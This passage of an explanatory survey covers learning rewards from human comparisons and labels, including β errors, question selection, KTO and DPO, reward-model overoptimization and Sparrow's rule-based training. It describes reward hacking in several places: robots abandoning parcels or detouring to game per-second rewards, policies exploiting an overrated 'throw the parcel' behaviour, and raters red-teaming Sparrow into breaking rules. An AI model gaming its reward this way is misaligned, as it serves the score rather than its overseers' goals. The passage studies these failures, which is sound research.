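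The constant can make a robot behave badly if it learns from clips of equal length and then performs tasks that vary in length. Adding the same amount to the reward for each second changes no comparison between two ten-second clips, but it can change the ranking of whole deliveries. For example, a direct delivery might take 60 seconds and be worth 2, while a detour takes 120 seconds and is worth 1. Adding 0.02 per second makes the totals 3.2 and 3.4, so the robot takes the detour. Subtracting 0.06 per second instead lowers the direct delivery to −1.6. Abandoning the parcel after five seconds, originally worth −1, drops only to −1.3, so the robot abandons it. Some systems in Kaufmann and colleagues' survey similarly left a game early to escape negative rewards.

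Comparing clips of different lengths removes this ambiguity. Skalse and colleagues show that if people compare clips of every length, including single steps and an empty clip, their answers determine the reward of every step. An empty clip has a total reward of 0, so a comparison with it works like a label whose threshold is 0. The result assumes unlimited answers, a known β and mistakes that follow the standard formula exactly.

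When a person sometimes makes mistakes in comparing behaviours, their frequency shows how strong her preferences are as well as how she ranks the behaviours. Error-free answers would reveal only the ranking. For example, if an owner picks A over B 73% of the time and A over D 99% of the time, her preference for A over D is the stronger one.

The size of the gaps between rewards matters when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose one plan gives B for certain, and another gives A or D with equal probability. The order A, B, D is consistent with rewards of 2, 1 and −3, which make the gamble worth −0.5, so B is better. It is also consistent with 10, 1 and 0, which make the gamble worth 5, so the gamble is better. Skalse and colleagues therefore single out error-free comparisons as insufficient for choosing the best policy under uncertainty.

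### When no set of scores fits

*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) starts from the data instead of assuming that people have a true reward. A typical record contains a prompt, the reply that won and the reply that lost. Such data determine Bradley–Terry scores only up to a constant, which can differ from prompt to prompt because both replies in a record answer the same prompt. A score of 3 for a poem and 2 for some medical advice therefore doesn't mean the poem is better, or that either is acceptable. The constant doesn't affect which reply to a given prompt scores highest, but a chatbot needs it to decide whether any of its replies is good enough.

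Real preferences may not fit any set of scores. Pukdee and colleagues prove that training then finds the Bradley–Terry model whose predicted percentages are closest to the real ones. They measure closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, averaged over the pairs in the data, so pairs that people compared more often count more.

Whoever selects the pairs can change the ranking without changing anyone's opinion. Suppose 60% of people prefer reply X to Y, 60% prefer Y to Z, and 60% prefer Z to X, which is possible when people have different tastes. If all three pairs appear equally often in the data, the model gives the replies equal scores. If X–Y and Y–Z each appear ten times as often as Z–X, the model predicts that about 65% of people prefer X to Z, although 60% prefer Z.

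Pukdee and colleagues also find that scores always fit when the winning and losing replies to each prompt come independently from two separate sources. Designers can arrange this by having one program write "good" replies and another write "bad" ones. A reply's score is then the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the good source to its probability under the bad one. Because the score measures the difference between the two sources, it reflects what people want only to the extent that the designers chose the sources well.

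Even when scores do fit, the number of comparisons needed to learn them depends on the *margin* (how clear the preferences are) and on *connectivity* (how well the pairs link the behaviours). If the delivery robot's owner compares only A with B and C with D, her answers won't show whether she prefers the pavement to the flowerbed, however many she gives.

### What labels leave open, and what the two settle together

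However many error-free labels the owner gives, they don't show how behaviours within a class rank against each other. Ratings don't show how behaviours with the same rating rank either. Kharyal and colleagues criticise an earlier method for pushing the predicted total rewards of all behaviours with the same rating towards one value, because doing so can rule out the person's true reward. Their method requires only that higher-rated behaviours score higher. They prove that, if the ratings contain no mistakes, this method keeps every reward function that fits the ratings and no others.

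Mistakes help with labels too. If the owner accepts A 88% of the time and B 73% of the time, enough independent labels will reveal the order. But this is slow, because the first label gives only 0.03 bits of information about the order. It also fails if she repeats the same mistakes, or if she never rejects either behaviour.

Skalse and colleagues proved that if each of two data sources can settle something the other cannot, the two together leave less open than either does alone. They did not analyse acceptability labels, but the theorem covers any two sources of data. Error-free labels and comparisons meet its condition, since comparisons give the order of behaviours and labels give the threshold. Once comparisons have put 1,000 behaviours in order, ten error-free labels are enough to locate the threshold, because each label can halve the range in which it could lie.

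Neither kind of answer covers situations that never came up. If no behaviour in the data crosses ice, any reward for crossing ice is consistent with the answers. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* includes a related proof that even unlimited feedback from one environment can leave the reward ambiguous, and its method chooses several environments to ask about. Asking about invented behaviours can also provide the missing information.

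Demonstrations also show only which action the person chose, not how much she minds each possible result. Suppose that crossing a wet lawn makes the robot slip half the time, with a reward of −4 for slipping and +2 for staying upright. The average is −1, so the owner avoids the lawn. A reward model with the two numbers swapped gives the same average and the same demonstrations. On a dry day, when the robot slips only 10% of the time, the true average is 1.4 and the swapped model's is −3.4. Skalse and colleagues prove that a reward learned from demonstrations can be almost arbitrary in this way wherever a new environment works differently. In this example, asking the owner to compare a crossing with a slip to one without would show which model is right.

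### Choosing the next question

A program can use information gain to select questions. It keeps a large sample of reward functions that fit the answers so far, calculates the expected gain for each possible question, presents the one with the highest, and updates the sample after the answer. Planning the whole series of questions in advance is computationally intractable, so programs usually select one question at a time.

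An older rule, called volume removal, selects the question expected to eliminate the most reward functions. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) identifies a serious flaw in this rule. In its example, a robot that picks up plates has to learn how fast its owner wants it to move, from 0 to 10 metres per second. To split the possibilities in half, it asks whether she prefers 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second. She can't tell the two speeds apart, so her answer is close to random.

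They also prove that the best question under volume removal is one whose two options are identical. The answer to such a question is as uncertain as possible, and the rule doesn't distinguish uncertainty that comes from the program's ignorance from uncertainty that comes from the person's. In practice the rule still produces useful questions, because the computer's search usually stops before it finds this useless one.

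Information gain subtracts the person's uncertainty from the program's. For example, suppose the owner's ideal speed is either 3 or 7 metres per second, and her reward falls by 1 for each metre per second away from it. Asking her to choose between 4.9 and 5.1 splits the possibilities as evenly as asking her to choose between 3 and 7, but the first question yields only 0.007 bits while the second yields 0.87, because she can easily answer the second.

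Bıyık and colleagues tested both rules with 15 people on two simulators (a car and a robot that tosses objects into baskets) and with 12 people on a real robot arm. Each person answered 30 questions in random order, 15 from each rule, without knowing which rule had produced each question. People rated the information-gain questions easier in all three settings. On the two simulators, they also preferred the behaviour trained on their answers to those questions.

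However, volume removal is a weak baseline. In computer simulations of the same methods, information gain produced only slightly fewer wrong answers than choosing questions at random, though it is also meant to make each answer more informative. Also, the program may rate a question as easy when the person finds it hard. Under the standard answer model, a large difference in reward always makes a comparison easy, but people overlook the large difference in Xing's "hard because hidden" pairs. The program would overestimate the information gained from such a pair and might select it for that reason. Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge that their method works well only if its model of the person is accurate.

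The same calculation can be used to decide when a program should stop asking questions. Bıyık and colleagues subtract a penalty, such as one for the person's time, from each question's information gain. They prove that the program should stop when the penalty exceeds the gain for every remaining question. The designer has to decide how many bits of information a minute of someone's time is worth, because that number cannot be derived mathematically.

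Jeon and colleagues extend the rule to choosing what kind of question to ask. At each step, the program calculates the expected gain from each kind of feedback, such as a comparison or a demonstration, and requests the kind with the highest expected gain. In the delivery example, it would request a label when its uncertainty is about the flowerbed and a comparison when its uncertainty is about punctuality.

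### When the program trusts people too much

All these calculations depend on β. Suppose C is really worth −1 and the owner's β is 1, but the program assumes 3. After one "unacceptable" label, the program assigns a 95% probability to C being worth −1, although the label justifies only 73%. The owner mistakenly says "acceptable" 27% of the time, and the program then assigns 95% to the wrong value. It also overestimates the information in a label, at 0.72 bits instead of 0.16, so it may stop requesting labels too early.

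Assuming too low a β does less damage. If the program assumed a β of one third, a single label would raise its confidence only to 58%. It would need more answers but would not become overconfident.

In this example, more labels would eventually correct an overconfident program, since most of her answers are right. That may not happen when the program combines several kinds of feedback. If it gives a user's careless click as much weight as an annotator's careful label, and there are far more clicks, the clicks can outweigh the labels no matter how many of the clicks are mistakes.

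Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, studied this in simulations and with real people. They found that overestimating β could badly damage both the learned reward and the behaviour based on it. Estimating β separately for each kind of feedback gave better results than using a default value, even when people's mistakes were systematic and did not follow the standard formula. As the previous section showed, we cannot separate β from the scale of the reward using preferences alone, so estimating β requires some questions for which the experimenters already know the reward.

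### Demonstrations first, comparisons later

Jeon and colleagues tested the choice between demonstrations and comparisons in eight simulated worlds, each a 25-by-25 grid of coloured squares. The reward for a route depended on the red, green and blue in the squares it crossed, so the program had to learn three weights. It asked ten questions in four of the worlds, and the researchers then tested it in the other four. They repeated this for 50 different true rewards.

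Demonstrations were best at first, when the program knew little, and comparisons were best later, for fine-tuning. A program that could ask for either found better routes than one that used only demonstrations, and needed fewer questions than one that used only comparisons. Earlier researchers had set this order by hand, in robotics and in Atari games.

The pattern makes sense because a demonstrated route must be at least as good as every alternative, so it rules out many reward functions at once, while a comparison rules out about half at best. But demonstrations show only the best routes, and once the program can predict those, another demonstration adds nothing. A comparison can involve any two routes, including two nobody would choose.

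*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* supports this explanation. Demonstrations narrowed down the reward most when there were five answers of each kind, but comparisons did so when answers were unlimited. Emergency stops narrowed it down least in both cases.

Both analyses assume that people make no mistakes. In Jeon and colleagues' experiment, the program treated each answer as certain and chose its questions by a form of volume removal, which is safe only under that assumption. Ghosal and colleagues found that comparisons can become more informative than demonstrations when people perform a task very badly, even if β is the same for both. So the order could be wrong for tasks that people can judge but not perform.

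### Combining four kinds of feedback

A program that learns a separate reward from each kind of feedback has to combine them. *MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, 2026) describes the earlier *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* as a large-scale study that merged separately trained reward models. Merging is difficult because each model has its own scale and its own arbitrary constant, so averaging two models is like averaging a temperature in Celsius with one in Fahrenheit.

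Baur and colleagues instead fit one reward to all the answers, with a different answer model for each kind. They used comparisons, demonstrations, ratings on a five-step scale and emergency stops. They tested this on three small grid worlds and three standard control tasks: swinging up a jointed pendulum (Acrobot), balancing a pole on a cart (CartPole) and landing a spacecraft (LunarLander). On the grids, each kind of feedback left a recognisable gap. Demonstrations gave confident reward estimates only along the expert's path. Comparisons gave information about more of the grid but could lead the program to overvalue places the robot passed through often. Ratings identified the goal, and stops identified what to avoid.

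In the main experiment, a score of 0 means the policy did no better than random actions, and 100 means it matched a policy trained on the true reward. The combined method had an advantage because it received all the feedback that the single-feedback methods received separately: 64 comparisons, 64 ratings, 256 stops and one demonstration on each grid. Baur and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment in which every method received the same total number of answers.

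| Environment | Best single kind, main experiment | All four kinds, main experiment | Best single kind, equal totals | All four kinds, equal totals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cliff grid | 84.1 (stops) | 100.0 | 61.6 (ratings) | 61.9 |
| Sparse grid | 95.0 (demonstrations) | 100.0 | 70.0 (comparisons) | 52.9 |
| Trap grid | 78.3 (comparisons) | 95.3 | 74.5 (comparisons) | 46.3 |
| Acrobot | 99.7 (demonstrations) | 97.9 | 99.8 (ratings and stops) | 99.8 |
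| CartPole | 100.0 (ratings) | 100.0 | 100.0 (all) | 100.0 |
| LunarLander | 115.7 (demonstrations) | 93.5 | 115.7 (demonstrations) | 112.4 |

With the same total number of answers, using all four kinds never clearly beat the best single kind, and on two of the grids it did much worse. The control tasks provide little evidence on this, since nearly every method reached about 100 on Acrobot and CartPole, and demonstrations alone were best on LunarLander. Much of the advantage in the main experiment therefore seems to come from having more feedback. However, demonstrations combined with ratings scored 99.1 on the cliff grid and 88.2 on the sparse grid, well above any single kind. Combining two kinds that fill each other's gaps can help, but spreading 64 answers over four kinds may leave too few of each.

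The grid results are also unstable. Under equal totals, many of the averages have a standard error of 10 points or more. On the cliff grid, demonstrations alone scored 80.4 when there was only one, but 45.4 in the second experiment, which allowed many more.

In a final test, Baur and colleagues gave the program the wrong β. They made the simulated comparisons almost random, with a β of 0.01, while the program assumed 5. The score on the sparse grid fell from 80 to 20 with comparisons alone, but only from 100 to 90 with all four kinds of answer. The other kinds made up for bad comparisons but could not make up for bad demonstrations. When the demonstrator's true β was 0.1 and the program assumed 10, the combined score fell from 100 to 50 on the sparse grid and to 38 on the cliff grid, about as low as when all four kinds were corrupted at once. Demonstrations from an expert are valuable because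 one can outweigh many other answers, but for the same reason they do harm when the program wrongly treats the demonstrator as an expert.

Formulas generated all the feedback in these experiments. Except in the tests with a wrong β and similar errors, the program interpreted the answers with the same kinds of formulas, so it had the right answer model from the start. The researchers also spaced the rating steps so that each was used about equally often, whereas some of Kharyal and colleagues' participants put only one clip in a class. The simulated supervisor decided when to press stop by adding up how far each action fell short of the best possible one, which a real supervisor rarely knows. The simulations also left out fatigue and shifting thresholds. The experiments can show which kinds of feedback complement each other when the answer models are right, but ranking the four kinds for real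 people would require real people's answers and the time each answer took.

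## Training a reward model on labels and comparisons

A reward model is usually a neural network. Training adjusts the network in small steps to reduce a *loss*, a formula that measures how badly its predictions fit people's answers. Comparisons and labels use almost the same loss but produce scores with different meanings.

### The loss for comparisons

The loss for a comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the Bradley–Terry formula, applied to the model's scores, gives to the person's actual answer:

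loss = −ln σ(r̂(winner) − r̂(loser))

Here r̂ is the model's score. Suppose an early model scores A, the punctual delivery, at 1 and B, the late one, at 2. It then assigns a 27% probability to the owner preferring A. If she does prefer A, the loss is −ln 0.27 = 1.31. Training raises A's score and lowers B's, and when A scores 2 and B scores 1, the loss falls to 0.31.

Each answer raises the preferred option's score relative to the other's, by an amount proportional to 1 − σ(difference), which is 0.73 at the start of this example and 0.27 at the end. If the owner picks A 73% of the time, the changes cancel out on average once A's score is 1 higher than B's. If she picks A every time, the gap keeps growing, so designers add a penalty to keep the network from producing extreme scores.

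Christiano and colleagues used this loss with a few adjustments. Their model scored every moment of a clip and added up the scores. A tie counted as half a win for each clip, and the program discarded pairs that the person could not compare. They also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, because people sometimes misclick even when the difference is obvious. This keeps every predicted probability between 5% and 95%. If the delivery robot's owner accidentally prefers D, the busy road, to A, the plain loss pushes their scores with a force of 0.99. The 10% allowance reduces that force to 0.11, so a single mistake changes the scores much less.

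### The training loop

While the policy trains in Christiano and colleagues' system, a person compares pairs of clips from its recent behaviour, and the reward model learns from all the comparisons so far.

To choose the pairs, the program trains three reward models on different random samples of the answers. It draws ten times as many candidate pairs as it needs and keeps those on which the three models' predictions differ most. The researchers call this a crude approximation, and on some tasks it did worse than choosing pairs at random. The program collects answers more often early in training, and halves the rate each time the length of training doubles.

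The main tests used tasks that already had a reward function. The researchers hid it from the policy and used it only to measure the result. On eight simulated robotics tasks, policies trained with 700 human answers per task nearly matched policies trained on the true reward.

Results on seven Atari games, with 5,500 human answers each, were mixed. On Qbert, the policy never learned to beat the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing. On Enduro, a driving game, the policy did better than the same kind of algorithm with access to the real score, because people rewarded any progress towards overtaking another car. People spent between 30 minutes and five hours on each task. The researchers estimated that training on an Atari game cost about $25 for computing and $36 for labour at the US minimum wage.

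The researchers then taught behaviours that had no reward function. The backflip took roughly 900 answers, a simulated running robot learned to move forward on one leg from 800, and a car in Enduro learned to stay level with other cars from about 1,300. The researchers gave these answers themselves, whereas contractors who knew nothing about the algorithm had answered for most of the earlier tasks. The backflip therefore shows what an expert can teach in an hour, and a newcomer might need longer.

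The questions have to continue throughout training. When the researchers collected all the answers at the start, the reward model learned only part of the goal because it had seen only early, clumsy behaviour. On Pong, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and repeated the same rally endlessly.

The researchers also replaced the comparisons with the exact total reward of each clip, which contains more information. The comparisons still worked much better on the robotics tasks, probably because the totals varied so widely that they were hard for the network to predict. Neither was consistently better on Atari.

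### From labels to a reward

A program that learns from labels trains a classifier, a network that gives each class a probability. Its *cross-entropy* loss for one label is −ln p(c), where p(c) is the probability the classifier gives to c, the class the person chose. If the classifier gives "unacceptable" a probability of 0.6 for the flowerbed route and the owner calls it unacceptable, the loss is 0.51.

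The policy needs one number to maximise, so the program has to convert the class probabilities. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, did this for the classes good, neutral and unsafe with a weighted average:

R = Σ p(c) · R_c

The designer, not the labeler, chooses a fixed value R_c for each class c. Reddy and colleagues require only that the value for "unsafe" is no higher than the value for "neutral", and the value for "neutral" no higher than the value for "good".

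That leaves the designer to decide how much risk the system takes. Suppose "good" is worth 1, "neutral" 0 and "unsafe" −1. The classifier gives a quick route across the road a 90% chance of "good" and a 10% chance of "unsafe", while a slow route along the pavement is certainly "neutral". The road scores 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 and the pavement 0, so the robot crosses the road. It switches to the pavement only if the designer makes "unsafe" worth less than −9. In general, the robot accepts any chance of "unsafe" below

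(R_good − R_neutral) / (R_good − R_unsafe)

which is 50% for the values 1, 0 and −1.

A designer who values "unsafe" at −1,000 as a precaution gets a useless robot. Classifiers rarely give a class a probability of exactly zero, and a 0.2% chance of "unsafe" lowers the expected value of a good delivery to 0.998 − 2, or about −1, so the robot stays at the depot if waiting there is "neutral". To find a sensible value, the designer could ask the owner to compare gambles, such as a certain late delivery against a punctual one with a small chance of a dangerous crossing.

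The probabilities are also ambiguous. A 10% chance of "unsafe" may mean that one crossing in ten nearly ends in an accident, or that every crossing is the same and one labeller in ten objects to it. The formula treats these cases alike, although an owner might care much more about the near-accidents.

Reddy and colleagues classify single steps rather than whole behaviours, so the rewards add up over time. If a good step gets 1 and an unsafe step gets −1, two good steps more than make up for an unsafe one. A policy can also collect reward by staying in a good situation or returning to it. In their driving game, only a new patch of road counts as good, so a car gets no reward for driving in circles.

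### When labels preserve the order

With two classes, worth 1 and 0, the reward is the probability the classifier assigns to "acceptable". If the classifier learns from many of the error-prone owner's labels, its probabilities will approach her acceptance rates of 88% for A and 73% for B, so the reward still ranks A above B.

If she never makes a mistake, the loss pushes both probabilities towards 1, and any remaining difference depends on incidental details of training, such as how many examples of each behaviour the classifier saw. The same happens with C and D, except that the loss pushes their probabilities towards 0. A designer who cleans the data by replacing each set of conflicting labels with the majority label would also lose the order.

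Even accurate probabilities distort the differences in reward between behaviours. The four behaviours have true rewards of 2, 1, −1 and −3, but their probabilities are 0.88, 0.73, 0.27 and 0.05. Suppose the robot can either take the flowerbed route, C, or try a plan that leads to B 45% of the time and to the busy road, D, 55% of the time. The plan's true average reward is −1.2, so the owner prefers C, at −1. But the plan's average probability is 0.36 and C's is 0.27, so the robot chooses the plan. This happens because probabilities compress differences near the bottom of the scale, so a very bad behaviour scores too close to a merely bad one.

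Taking the *log odds* of each probability, ln(p/(1 − p)), undoes this distortion and gives back 2, 1, −1 and −3. But log odds have no upper or lower limit, so a small error in a probability near 0 or 1 becomes a large error in the reward.

### Kahneman–Tversky Optimization

A language model can also learn without a separate reward model. It already gives every possible reply a probability, so training can raise or lower that probability directly. *Direct Preference Optimization* (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, does this with comparisons. It gives a reply y the score

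r(y) = ln(π(y) / π_ref(y))

where π(y) is the reply's probability under the model in training and π_ref(y) its probability under a fixed copy from before training. The score is 0 at the start and becomes positive for replies that training has made more likely. DPO multiplies it by a constant and uses the result in the comparison loss in place of r̂.

Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, proposed a loss for labels, Kahneman–Tversky Optimization. Each example is one prompt with one reply that somebody has called good or bad, and no second reply is necessary:

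loss for a good reply = λ_D · (1 − σ(k(r − z)))

loss for a bad reply = λ_U · (1 − σ(k(z − r)))

A good reply's loss falls as its score r rises above the reference point z, and a bad reply's loss falls as r drops below z. The constant k, often 0.1, sets how quickly the loss levels off. For example, if training has made a reply 148 times as likely, r is 5. With z = 2, k = 0.1 and both weights λ set to 1, the reply's loss is 0.43 if it is good and 0.57 if it is bad.

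The reference point, z, is the average of r over the replies the model currently writes. This average is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, the standard measure of how far a model has moved from its starting point. If the model makes a good reply more likely through a crude change that affects everything it writes, z rises along with r and the loss does not improve, so the model has to learn what sets the good reply apart. Removing z lowered scores by 4.0 percentage points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

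Calculating z exactly would mean generating many new replies, which is slow. Instead, the program pairs each prompt in a small batch with the reply to the next prompt, averages r over these mismatched pairs, and uses 0 if the average is negative. Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that this estimate is biased.

The weights λ_D and λ_U compensate for unequal numbers of labels. When there are ten bad replies for every good one, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend making λ_D 10 to 15 times λ_U, so that the good replies together count 1 to 1.5 times as much as the bad ones. For tasks such as preventing toxic replies, they suggest giving the bad replies more weight.

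KTO is named after Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose prospect theory describes how people value gains and losses of money relative to a reference point. In their theory, losses count about twice as much as gains, whereas KTO usually worked best when good examples counted slightly more than bad ones. Ethayarajh and colleagues say that people almost certainly judge text differently from monetary gambles. KTO's reference point, z, describes the model rather than the labeller, so it does not correct for a labeller whose threshold for calling an example good changes.

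KTO differs from the comparison loss in how it treats data that contradict the model's scores. Under the comparison loss, a comparison that completely contradicts the scores changes them by nearly the maximum amount, whereas a label that does so barely changes them under KTO. This protects the model from mislabelled examples, but it may also stop the model from learning difficult ones.

### How well KTO works

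Ethayarajh and colleagues compared KTO mainly with DPO, on models from 1 billion to 30 billion parameters, using the language model GPT-4 to judge the replies. When the models were first trained to imitate good replies, KTO did about as well as DPO. Without that stage, KTO did better on three Llama models, significantly so on two, and the methods did not differ significantly on the Pythia models. In a separate test, a model trained with KTO solved 53.5% of the GSM8K problems, against 40.0% with DPO.

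These results are weaker evidence about acceptability labels than they seem, because the researchers made the labels from comparisons, calling every winner good and every loser bad. If the delivery robot's owner compared A with B, this method would label the late delivery "bad", although she finds it acceptable. The labels would therefore show which of the two she prefers, whereas her own labels, if she made no mistakes, would mark both as acceptable.

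To check whether KTO depended on pairs, Ethayarajh and colleagues kept only one reply for each prompt. On one dataset this removed 72% of the training data, and KTO still beat reference replies 63.1% of the time, compared with 60.0% for DPO on the full data, though the margins of error overlap. Each remaining label also still recorded whether the reply had beaten the one removed.

Code can be labeled without comparisons, because a program can test whether a solution works. *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (2026) trained models on the same collection of solutions with KTO, which used individual passes and failures, and with DPO, which used pairs of one passing and one failing solution. The two methods differed by at most 0.012 on each of seven scores. The pairs did not rank working programs against each other, so they gave DPO no information beyond the pass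 and fail labels.

*An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) tested how well several methods carry over to a new subject. In one experiment, models learned from people's preferences about summaries of Reddit posts and then summarised news articles. The table gives the percentage of cases in which an AI judge preferred Llama-3.1-8B's summary to the reference summary.

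| Training data | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit only | 38.3 | 51.1 |
| Imitation of Reddit and news summaries, then Reddit preferences | 68.5 | 55.4 |
| Imitation of news summaries, then Reddit preferences | 56.8 | 56.4 |
| Artificial preferences about news | 78.5 | 83.0 |

The best method depended on the data, and changing the data usually made more difference than changing the method. For the artificial preferences, a larger model wrote a summary of each article, and the researchers marked it as better than the original summary. Imitating the larger model's summaries scored 83.4%, as high as KTO. These tests make KTO a reasonable choice for someone who has only labels, but because KTO's labels again came from splitting pairs, they do not show that a real thumbs up is as useful as a comparison.

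### Why pushing harder makes behaviour worse

A reward model makes mistakes, and a policy that maximises its score will favour behaviour the model overrates. Suppose 100 deliveries are equally good, but the model scores some too high and others too low. The delivery with the highest score is then the one the model overrates most. This error tends to grow as the policy compares more deliveries.

If the errors are random and follow a normal distribution, as the true rewards do, this effect only slows progress. On average, the share of each gain in score that is real is

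variance of true reward / (variance of true reward + variance of error)

When quality and error have equal variances, half of every gain in score is real, so quality still goes up. Quality can fall only if the errors are of a different kind, which often arise when the policy produces behaviour unlike anything people judged. For example, a reward model might have learned from ordinary deliveries that faster is better. It would then give its highest score to a robot that throws the parcel over the gate, because that is faster than any of those deliveries.

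In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how the quality of a language model's replies rises and then falls as the model is optimised against a reward model. Human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, which they used to train smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against a smaller reward model and scored its replies with the gold one.

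As optimisation went on, the small model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. The curves depend on d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. When the program simply generated n replies and kept the one with the highest score, the gold score followed

gold score = d(a − b·d)

and with reinforcement learning it followed

gold score = d(a − b·ln d)

The constants a and b depend on the reward model and the method. For the best of n replies, quality peaks at d = a/2b and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. With reinforcement learning, it returns to its starting level at about 2.7 times the peak distance. Gao and colleagues chose the formula for the best of n after seeing results for up to 1,000 replies, and it correctly predicted the curve up to 60,000.

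Larger reward models and more data gave better results, and fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were nearly useless. To keep the policy close to its starting point, many designers subtract a KL divergence penalty from the reward. In these experiments the penalty worked like stopping training early and did not improve the gold score at a given distance from the starting point, though the researchers warn that this may depend on their settings.

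Training without a reward model does not avoid overoptimization. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train a language model directly on comparisons, using GPT-4's judgments to measure quality. The formula that describes overoptimization in reinforcement learning also fit the results of these methods well.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, worked out how far a policy can usefully move for a given amount of data. In their model, each possible reply has a quality drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation s. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, the average improvement is at most

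s · √(2 · min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

where p is the fraction of all replies that suit a given prompt. The reason for the logarithm is simple. M comparisons can involve at most 2M replies, and the best of many random draws improves very slowly as the number of draws grows. If p is 1, going from 10,000 to 100,000 comparisons raises the limit from about 4.5 to 4.9 standard deviations. The useful KL divergence rises by only 2.3, and moving further than the data support adds risk without adding to the limit.

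The assumption that each reply's quality is independent is unrealistic, because a reward model can learn from one reply about similar ones. The formula still explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results of Aouad and colleagues' experiments, in which a gold model with 70 billion parameters labelled up to 300,000 comparisons. Like Gao and colleagues, they used a model in place of people, so their experiments leave out people's systematic mistakes, which more data would not remove.

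### Does a limit on the score help?

A comparison score can grow without limit, while an acceptability score from a classifier cannot exceed the value of the best class. Suppose a comparison model gives A a score of 2 and the thrown parcel a score of 10. Passing these scores through σ, as in a classifier with a threshold of 0, would turn them into 0.88 and 0.99995. Throwing the parcel still scores higher, because σ never changes the order, but its advantage shrinks from 8 to 0.12. The limit helps only when something else, such as a KL penalty, also holds the policy back. If switching to throwing adds 1 to the KL penalty, only the policy with the unlimited score switches.

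Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, applied such a limit to a reward model trained on comparisons. They subtracted a reference reply's score from the score of each new reply and applied σ to the difference, which made the reward the predicted probability that the new reply beats the reference. They then trained a small language model by reinforcement learning with each type of reward, and an AI judge compared the results with the model before this training. After correction for length, the model trained with the limited reward won 70.8% of the time, while the one trained with the ordinary reward won 0.1%.

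Some other limits failed. One method limited scores to within one standard deviation of their running average, and its model won 0.0% of the time. The running average probably rose with the policy's scores, which raised the limit too. Another method rescaled the scores to between 0 and 1, using the lowest and highest seen so far, and its model won 67.0% of the time.

The limit also made less difference with another training algorithm, GRPO, which scores each reply relative to others for the same prompt. GRPO has no *critic*, a network that some algorithms use to predict future reward, so Fu and colleagues take this as support for their view that very large rewards disrupt the critic. Much of the benefit may therefore come from stable training rather than from resistance to a reward model's mistakes.

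A classifier trained on labels can still be confidently wrong about unfamiliar behaviour. In a simulated navigation task, Reddy and colleagues trained some classifiers only on places that the policy had visited. These classifiers learned that the goal was up and to the right, and also scored places beyond it as good. In a new environment, policies that relied on them failed 75% of the time, often by running into a trap that was missing from the training data. The limited score did not prevent this, because places wrongly classified as good could score as high as places that were good.

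As the scores of acceptable behaviours approach the reward limit, the policy gains less reward from exploiting the reward model's errors, but also less from improving. For example, a robot whose late deliveries already score 0.99 earns almost no extra reward for being punctual.

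## Splitting one judgement into yes-or-no questions

An acceptability label does not record the reason for it. Someone who gives a chatbot's reply a thumbs down may have found it false, rude, too long or dangerous, but the label is the same in each case. Designers can instead ask narrower yes-or-no questions, such as whether the reply gives medical advice or admits uncertainty. A program then combines the answers into one reward. Four answers carry up to four times as much information as one. Researchers call the list of questions a *rubric* or a checklist.

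### Sparrow: people judge one rule at a time

DeepMind used this approach to train Sparrow, a chatbot that could search the web. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022) lists 23 rules for Sparrow. For example, it must not threaten anyone, give financial advice or claim to have feelings. Paid raters did two tasks. In one, they read several possible replies and picked the best. In the other, each rater saw a single rule, tried to get Sparrow to break it, and then judged whether it had.

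DeepMind trained a separate reward model for each task. The preference model learned from the comparisons. The rule model received a conversation and the text of one rule, and learned to predict the probability that Sparrow had broken that rule. Because the rule was part of the input, one network could handle all the rules.

During reinforcement learning, the main part of the reward was the preference score plus the average of the rule scores. The two have different ranges, so the program first rescaled each by its own running mean and standard deviation. A reply one standard deviation more appealing than usual could therefore make up for being one standard deviation worse at following the rules, although nobody had decided that this trade-off was fair.

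Sparrow could also write eight candidate replies to a user, from which a program picked the one with the highest value of

preference factor × (rule score 1 × … × rule score n)^(1/n)

The preference factor lies between 0 and 1 and is 0.5 for an average reply. Each rule score is the predicted probability that the reply follows that rule. If a reply almost certainly breaks one rule, scoring 0.01 on it and 1 on the other 22, the rule part of the formula is still 0.82. With a preference factor of 0.7, that reply scores 0.57 overall. Sparrow's rules were therefore not hard limits, since this score is higher than that of an average reply that breaks no rules.

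People who tried to make the finished Sparrow break a particular rule succeeded in 8% of conversations. Training on preferences alone had made the replies more popular but increased rule-breaking, so the rule labels supplied information that the comparisons lacked. Five rules did not benefit: those on stereotypes, insults, microaggressions, medical advice and legal advice. DeepMind had collected less data on these to protect the raters' well-being. Glaese and colleagues also suspect that many raters who picked the best replies had never worked with the rules, and so may have chosen replies that broke them.

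### Rule-Based Rewards: a language model answers

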